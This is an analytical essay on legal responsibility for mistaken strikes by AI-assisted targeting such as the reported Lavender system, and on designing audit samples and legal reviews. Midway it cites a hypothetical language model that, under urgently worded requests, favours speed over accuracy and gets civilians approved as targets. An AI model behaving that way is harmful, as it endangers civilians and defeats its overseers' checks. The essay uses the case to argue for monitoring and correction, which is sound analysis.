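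In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) counts a failure as a genuine accident only if it happens despite all feasible precautions, or if nobody could foresee it despite proper care. He imagines drones that kill civilians because a pattern on traditional clothing, seen from a certain angle, confuses their software. Testing had included local clothing but had not revealed the problem, so the first deaths are accidents. Kwik argues that once the army learns the cause, it should prevent further deaths. He presents his method for doing this as best practice, and accepts that under stricter readings the law may not require it.

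The officers say they knew about Lavender's errors with second-hand phones, which makes those errors different from the drones' first failure. If the army could feasibly have checked who was using a phone, the resulting deaths were not accidents by Kwik's definition.

Devitt (2022), writing about moral responsibility, calls an action reckless if a person can foresee harm but does nothing to prevent it, and negligent if he does not consider the probable harm. The source who was prepared to accept the software's margin of error, and "to live with it", knew about the risk, so his attitude is much closer to recklessness than to negligence. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends on which court's law applies.

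The International Criminal Court (ICC) has the narrower standard. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that Article 30 of the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires both intent and knowledge. This excludes recklessness and dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk. The court reaffirmed this in the Katanga case. It would therefore find it difficult to convict a commander of attacking civilians if the commander wanted to kill militants and accepted that one target in ten would be someone else.

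According to the committee that reviewed the NATO campaign, the mental state required for an unlawful attack at the Yugoslavia tribunal was "intention or recklessness, not simple negligence". The committee added that anyone judging a commander's state of mind should consider his duty to do everything practicable to verify targets. Under this standard, a commander who knew the error rate and cancelled a practicable check would be at much greater risk of conviction.

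The tribunal's approach may not apply everywhere. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions whether recklessness is enough under customary law, because the claim that it is relies mainly on the decisions of international tribunals, while states have the main responsibility for trying such cases. But *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds significant evidence that the law already makes certain "mistakes" criminal.

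Even a standard that included recklessness might not cover most cases involving AI. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC statute* reports Bo's 2021 conclusion that dolus eventualis could be insufficient in most settings where people and machines work together. She reasoned that autonomous functions change what the people involved can know and foresee. Officers who have been given a measured error rate are in a different position because they have been told about the risk.

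The error rate also affects what a commander can claim not to have known. If 10 percent of strikes are mistakes and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 strikes is over 99 percent. A commander who approves thousands of strikes can be practically certain that some will be aimed at the wrong person, although he can't tell which. A prosecutor might argue that this is knowledge and not just awareness of a risk.

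However, the same argument would condemn almost any large campaign. An army that carefully verified 10,000 targets with 99 percent accuracy would also know that about 100 of its attacks would be mistaken. The law doesn't demand perfect verification, so knowing that some attacks will be mistaken can't be enough to make a commander guilty. It matters whether he had feasible ways to reduce the errors and chose not to use them.

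### When is a list indiscriminate?

An attack is indiscriminate if it isn't directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a method that can't be directed at one. Wolf accepts that an extremely high error rate could make the use of targeting software indiscriminate. Bo reports wide disagreement about where the limit lies, and asks whether it would be 50 percent or 70 percent. She also quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who thinks even a system that is right 99.9 percent of the time is not good enough if the military can't explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases.

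A list that is 90 percent correct is unlikely to be indiscriminate by Wolf's test. But if officers lowered the threshold one day and most of the added names were wrong, that day's list might be indiscriminate, so a commander could not rely on the 90 percent figure to defend it.

Inaccuracy can also be evidence of what an attacker intended. In a 1996 decision on Milan Martić, the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that a rocket attack on Zagreb with cluster warheads was meant to terrorise civilians, partly because the rocket was inaccurate. But it also relied on the absence of military objectives nearby and on Martić's own indications that he meant to attack the city. Those facts would be missing for an army that uses a mostly correct list to look for militants, so its known error rate would be weak evidence that it intended to kill civilians.

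The committee on the NATO campaign gives the best legal support for treating mistakes statistically. It wrote that judging whether an army tried hard enough to distinguish civilians should not necessarily mean focusing on a single incident, and that if precautions worked adequately "in a very high percentage of cases", their failure in a few does not necessarily make them inadequate. A defender of the Israeli officers could argue that 90 percent is high enough to meet this standard.

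That defence relies on the accuracy of the list, which doesn't measure whether the precautions succeed. A precaution succeeds when it stops an attack on the wrong person. Suppose a list is 90 percent correct and an army checks only that each target is male. If one in ten of the wrong names belongs to a woman, the check catches 10 percent of the mistakes and misses the rest. The committee was also advising a prosecutor on whether to investigate past attacks, so its remarks were not a court ruling and did not permit armies to abandon a precaution in future attacks.

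### Individuals and the state

In the attacks the officers describe, analysts judged the sample, a commander approved the lists, and officers like B. confirmed that the targets were men. Bo quotes Hathaway and Khan's account of how everyone involved in an ordinary strike can blame the commander or flaws in the intelligence. A figure of 90 percent makes it easier to shift blame, because the officer can point to the sample and the analysts can say they only measured the software.

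Courts may also blame the wrong person. Bo describes studies of aviation accidents in which responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Here, the officer who spent 20 seconds on a name would be the easiest to identify, but he had less influence over the error rate than whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough. Devitt holds that people are morally to blame only if they understood the situation and could have acted differently. An officer who had to treat nominations as orders would have a partial excuse, but he could not claim ignorance if he knew the error rate.

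A commander who merely neglected to order checks might escape conviction under the Rome Statute. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that the crime of unlawful attack in Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute criminalises launching the attack. Guilt for failing to act seems to apply only to crimes defined by their result. The reported approval would be an easier case because it was an act.

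Prosecutions are rare. Bo wrote in 2025 that there had been none for war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting systems. Hathaway and Khan recount that an American attack in 2015 killed 42 staff and patients at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and that a general said the hospital was "mistakenly struck". According to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), the military disciplined 16 people administratively and brought no criminal charges. Human Rights Watch called this inexplicable and said that there were precedents for prosecuting reckless war crimes.

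A state can break the law of armed conflict even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that military AI creates difficulties for individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for the responsibility of states. Investigators would have to establish whether the army did everything feasible to verify its targets, but they would not have to prove what B. or his commander was thinking. They would need records of how many analysts were available, how long they spent on each name and what evidence they could have obtained in time.

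## How can sampling support verification without replacing it?

Factories and law firms often check a sample and accept the rest unexamined, which is sensible under conditions that a target list mostly lacks. An army can still use samples to measure how well its software and reviewers perform, provided that people still examine every target, however good the sample results are.

### Where a sample can stand in for full inspection

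Buyers of manufactured goods use acceptance sampling to decide whether to take a batch, or lot. Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 electrical fuses. He can't test them all, because the test burns out the fuse, so he tests 100 at random and accepts the lot if no more than two fail. He will accept the lot about 92 percent of the time if 1 percent of the fuses are faulty, but only about 12 percent of the time if 5 percent are.

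In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection that nobody has time to read. Software sorts the collection, and lawyers read a random sample of the documents it marked irrelevant, a check called an elusion test. In the ACEDS example, the attorney thought 31 of the 252 documents the software passed over were relevant, or 12 percent. Lawyers who got that result from a sample might correct the software and run it again.

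These shortcuts work because the lot is uniform, the test is reliable, the parties set a limit beforehand and someone can correct the errors. Target lists meet most of these conditions poorly.

A random sample gives a fair average for any lot, but a buyer of fuses can apply that average to one box, or to next month's delivery, only if the same process made them all. A target list mixes strong and weak nominations, and officers keep adding names after the sample is checked, so the average can't be relied on for a single nomination or for names added later.

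Testing a fuse is simple because it either burns out at the right current or doesn't. Judging a document's relevance is harder, but a lawyer at least reads the document itself. An analyst who reviews a nomination reads records about a person, and these may be the same records that caused the software's error.

An army can easily set a passing score before it samples. Neither the Israeli officers nor the IDF mentions a score that Lavender had to reach. Without one, commanders can look at a result and then decide it is good enough, or keep sampling until they get a result they like. Suppose 80 percent of the names on a list are correct, and the list passes if at least 85 of 100 sampled names are right. A single sample would pass about 13 percent of the time, but an army that tried up to five times would have an even chance of a pass.

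The biggest difference is that nobody can undo an attack on the wrong man, whereas a supplier can replace a faulty fuse and a lawyer can hand over a missed document late. Faulty ammunition can also kill, but armies accept ammunition based on samples only because firing every shell would leave none to use. Examining the evidence on a name destroys nothing. Where a fault could be deadly and inspection is possible, armies inspect each item. For example, riggers check every parachute they pack, even if the last hundred had no faults.

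A buyer of fuses has a reason to set a strict limit on defects because he bears the consequences of the bad ones he accepts. A commander has less of this incentive because the errors he allows in a target list mostly put other people at risk.

### A sounder design

A better check would sample the list that officers are using now, at the current threshold and in the current area. A hypothetical case from Kwik shows why test conditions matter. Officers choose targets with the help of a language model that performed reliably in tests. Under pressure in the field, they word their requests urgently, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. A month later, although nobody has changed the software, a campaign group reports that many of the approved targets were civilians. A sample from the field could have revealed the problem much sooner than another test with calm users.

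Analysts should sample more heavily near the threshold, where mistakes are likely to be most common. In the earlier example, 96 percent of high-rated names were correct, but only 60 percent of those near the threshold were. Suppose a list has 2,500 high-rated names and 500 near the threshold. The table compares two ways of choosing 300 names to check.

| | Names near the threshold in the sample | 95 percent interval for those names | Margin of error for the whole list |
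|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the list | 50 | 46% to 72% | about 3 points |
| Half from each group | 150 | 52% to 67% | about 3 points |

Drawing half the sample from each group gives a clearer picture of the low-rated names without making the overall estimate worse, but the analysts then have to weight each group's result by its share of the list. High-rated names are five sixths of the list, so the list's precision is 90 percent (five sixths of 96 plus one sixth of 60). Without weighting, the analysts would get 78 percent.

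The reviewers should not see the ratings or know which people the software nominated, so the analysts can mix in people it did not nominate. Reviewers also need evidence that the software did not use. If they can't decide, they should record the nomination as unconfirmed, in line with the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

To correct for the reviewers' mistakes, the analysts should also include people whom the software once nominated and a later investigation cleared. If the reviewers wrongly confirm 5 of 50 such people, their estimated rate of confirming wrong names is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 21 percent.

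Before anyone sees the sample results, commanders should write down the minimum score and what will happen if the list falls short. The obvious response is to stop using the list until analysts have found the cause. An army could also re-examine every person already approved from the list, as buyers of goods sometimes inspect every item in a lot when a sample from it fails.

Approval should also state the threshold, data sources, area and definition of a target it covers, and a change to any of these would require a new test. It should have an end date as well, to guard against changes that nobody noticed or thought important, such as a slow fall in the number of fighters.

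### A weekly check, worked through

Suppose the software produces 3,000 nominations a week, about the rate at which Israel attacked targets early in the war. Each week, analysts examine 100 nominations at random, and the army suspends the software if fewer than 85 are right. The table shows how often the army would suspend it and how many of the other 2,900 nominations would be wrong.

| True precision | Chance of suspension in a given week | Wrong names among the 2,900 not sampled |
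|---|---|---|
| 95% | less than 0.1% | 145 |
| 90% | 4% | 290 |
| 85% | 43% | 435 |
| 80% | 87% | 580 |
| 75% | 99% | 725 |

If the true precision were 90 percent, the army would suspend the software by mistake about twice a year. If precision fell to 80 percent and stayed there, the check would catch the fall within two weeks about 98 percent of the time. A fall to 85 percent would take, on average, a little over two weeks to catch. Examining 200 names, with a limit of 170, would reduce false alarms to about 1 percent of weeks and catch a fall to 80 percent in about 96 percent of weeks.

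These figures assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they confirm half of the wrong names, a list that is 80 percent correct will look 90 percent correct, and the army will suspend the software in only 4 percent of weeks. Reviewers who rely on the same records as the software could therefore run this check every week without noticing that the number of wrong names had doubled.

Checking 100 of 3,000 names a week leaves 2,900 people unexamined, even if every check is perfect. If the list is 90 percent correct, those 2,900 include about 290 of the 300 wrong names.

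Sampling supports verification more directly if analysts draw the sample from targets that reviewers have already approved. Suppose 900 of 1,000 nominations are correct. Careful reviewers who catch 80 of the 100 mistakes will approve 920 targets, about 2 percent of them wrong. Reviewers who approve everything will pass on a list that is 10 percent wrong. If a second team with independent evidence examines 100 approved targets, and commanders investigate whenever the team finds six or more mistakes, the careless reviewers will be investigated about 94 percent of the time and the careful ones about 2 percent. The sample then tests whether reviewers are verifying targets, and every target still gets an individual review.

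### What the rules require

Governments require testing of military AI, but their rules on when to repeat it vary. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires "rigorous" measures, including testing and validation, for AI across U.S. national security agencies. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods, including methods for sustaining high-security systems after adoption. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. A weekly sample would help provide that ability. However, the memorandum sets no minimum accuracy and does not mention verifying individual targets. It also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

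The memorandum ordered that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The 2023 version, which Kwik quotes, requires a new senior review if a variant of an approved weapon differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Roughly the same changes should prompt a new sample check. However, the rule covers autonomous weapon systems, so it doesn't clearly apply to software that gives an officer a list of names.

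Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2016 that it reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. Belgium's 2018 procedure requires a new evaluation when relevant information emerges after a review. NATO's targeting cycle ends with an assessment of whether an attack had the desired effect. These assessments could provide data on mistaken targets, but Kwik says most focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim and rarely account for harm to civilians.

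American guidance on counter-drone weapons shows pressure to repeat fewer reviews and approve systems faster. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials may grant conditional or time-limited approvals when tests show low or manageable risk. They must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. The release mentions no similar duty to justify an approval. Some details may have changed, because *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance by 10 November 2026.

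### Legal review when a system changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel are not bound by the Protocol but carry out reviews. Fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews, according to a 2019 article cited in Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026).

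Buchan argues that Lavender is a means of warfare and therefore the kind of system Article 36 covers, even if people make the final decisions. A means of warfare is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so American lawyers might not have to review a similar program.

States disagree about when a review must be repeated. Buchan thinks that Article 36 doesn't require continuous review, but that a material change makes an existing system "new". For example, making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review, but converting software from defending a state's own network to attacking the enemy's would. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. By Buchan's standard, letting officers act on a list that analysts used to investigate first looks like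 a material change in use, even if nobody has altered the software. It is harder to say whether lowering the threshold for one day would count.

Reviewers can also attach conditions to their approval. Buchan imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well in other conditions. Reviewers could give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use. They could also approve nomination software only above a certain rating, only in the area where analysts tested it, and only as a source of leads. Buchan warns that developers can't always explain why an AI system performs well, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".

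A legal review assesses a system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. If an army's rules say that an analyst must examine each target, the lawyers will assess the software as an aid to analysts. They could approve it without considering what happens when officers act on its output directly, which is the practice the Israeli officers described.

### Learning from failures

Most rules on repeating a review apply only when the system or its surroundings change. Kwik points out that sometimes only people's knowledge changes. In his example of the urgent requests, the language model had always been able to react to urgency, but nobody knew. He therefore proposes iterative assessment, in which every approval is provisional. Officials would collect data from use, revise the legal assessment as they learn, and act on new restrictions immediately.

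Units would have to share information with each other as well as send it up the chain of command. One platoon that kills a civilian by mistake may consider it an isolated accident, but reports from several platoons could reveal a pattern. Kwik suggests that systems should record their inputs and outputs automatically, as flight recorders do, so that investigators can reconstruct failures.

Kwik recommends a broad response while the cause of a failure is unknown. For the urgent requests, he would suspend the software as soon as the errors were discovered. Once engineers had found the cause, the army could tell officers to avoid certain words. But a model that reacts to urgency might also react to anger or desperation, so he would retire it and test it extensively.

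A weekly sample would have given the army in that example the regular check of its results that it lacked. Random sampling also covers attacks that nobody has complained about, which an army would miss if it waited for reports of failures. But samples are poor at finding rare problems. If 1 percent of nominations share a particular fault, a random sample of 100 names will include none of them about 37 percent of the time, so an army also needs to verify each target.

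Kwik accepts that his proposal would take time, money and staff, and that tracking civilian harm in detail could divert resources from other operations. He assumes that the army has already met its ordinary duties to test systems and take precautions, and says iterative assessment should complement those duties.

### Could better audits make things worse?

A good audit might encourage officers to act on nominations without checking each one, which is the practice it is meant to prevent. By B.'s account, officers stopped checking once they saw that Lavender was usually right, and better evidence of its accuracy would have given them a stronger reason to stop. If independent reviewers measured a precision of 97 percent, and commanders renewed the approval every month, acting on the list without reading the files could look like a careful procedure. At 3,000 nominations a week, about 90 would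 still be wrong.

An opinion article on the military affairs website War on the Rocks argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of human oversight if they want the full advantage of AI. Its estimate that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision assumes that people make the decisions one after another. Fifty analysts working in parallel could check all 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day, with half an hour for each target.

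The article proposes redesigning oversight, not abandoning it, and suggests using AI to challenge each recommendation before an attack. For example, a second program could check every name, not just a sample, for evidence that a phone had changed hands. This would be an improvement if the program had access to other evidence. The article also predicts that governments will trust the technology more than they are comfortable doing now, and a good audit result would make that easier.

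Doing without audits would not solve the problem, though. Officers would still form an opinion of the software, as B. did, but from less reliable evidence. Commanders also have a legal reason to test it. Völkerrechtsblog argues that leaving the decision to a person doesn't meet their duty to verify if that person depends on opaque or insufficiently validated AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

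The danger of checking only a sample comes from what a good result allows people to do, and an army can limit that with written rules. Analysts could use the list as a source of leads if the sample passed and would have to stop using it if the sample failed, but neither result would permit an attack.

The Pentagon already has a similar rule for software development. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the department praises AI coding tools for their speed and quality but treats their code as unverified input under a policy in force since 8 September 2026. Developers must review this code as rigorously as code written by hand, even if the tool has a good record, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions.

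Reviewers may ignore a written rule when commanders press them for more targets. The IDF says its directives forbid analysts to rely on Lavender alone, but if the officers are right, analysts did so anyway. Commanders therefore need to check that reviewers are following the rule, for example by comparing the share of nominations that reviewers reject with the share found to be wrong in the audits.
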